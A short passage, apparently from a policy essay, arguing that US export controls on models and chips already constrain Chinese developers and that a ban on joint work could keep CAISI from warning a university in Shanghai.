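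These measures limit access to American models and chips, which Chinese developers need and cannot easily replace. They work whether or not officials from the two countries are allowed to meet. A ban on joint work would add little to them. Unless Congress made an exception for safety, the ban could also stop CAISI from warning the university in Shanghai.
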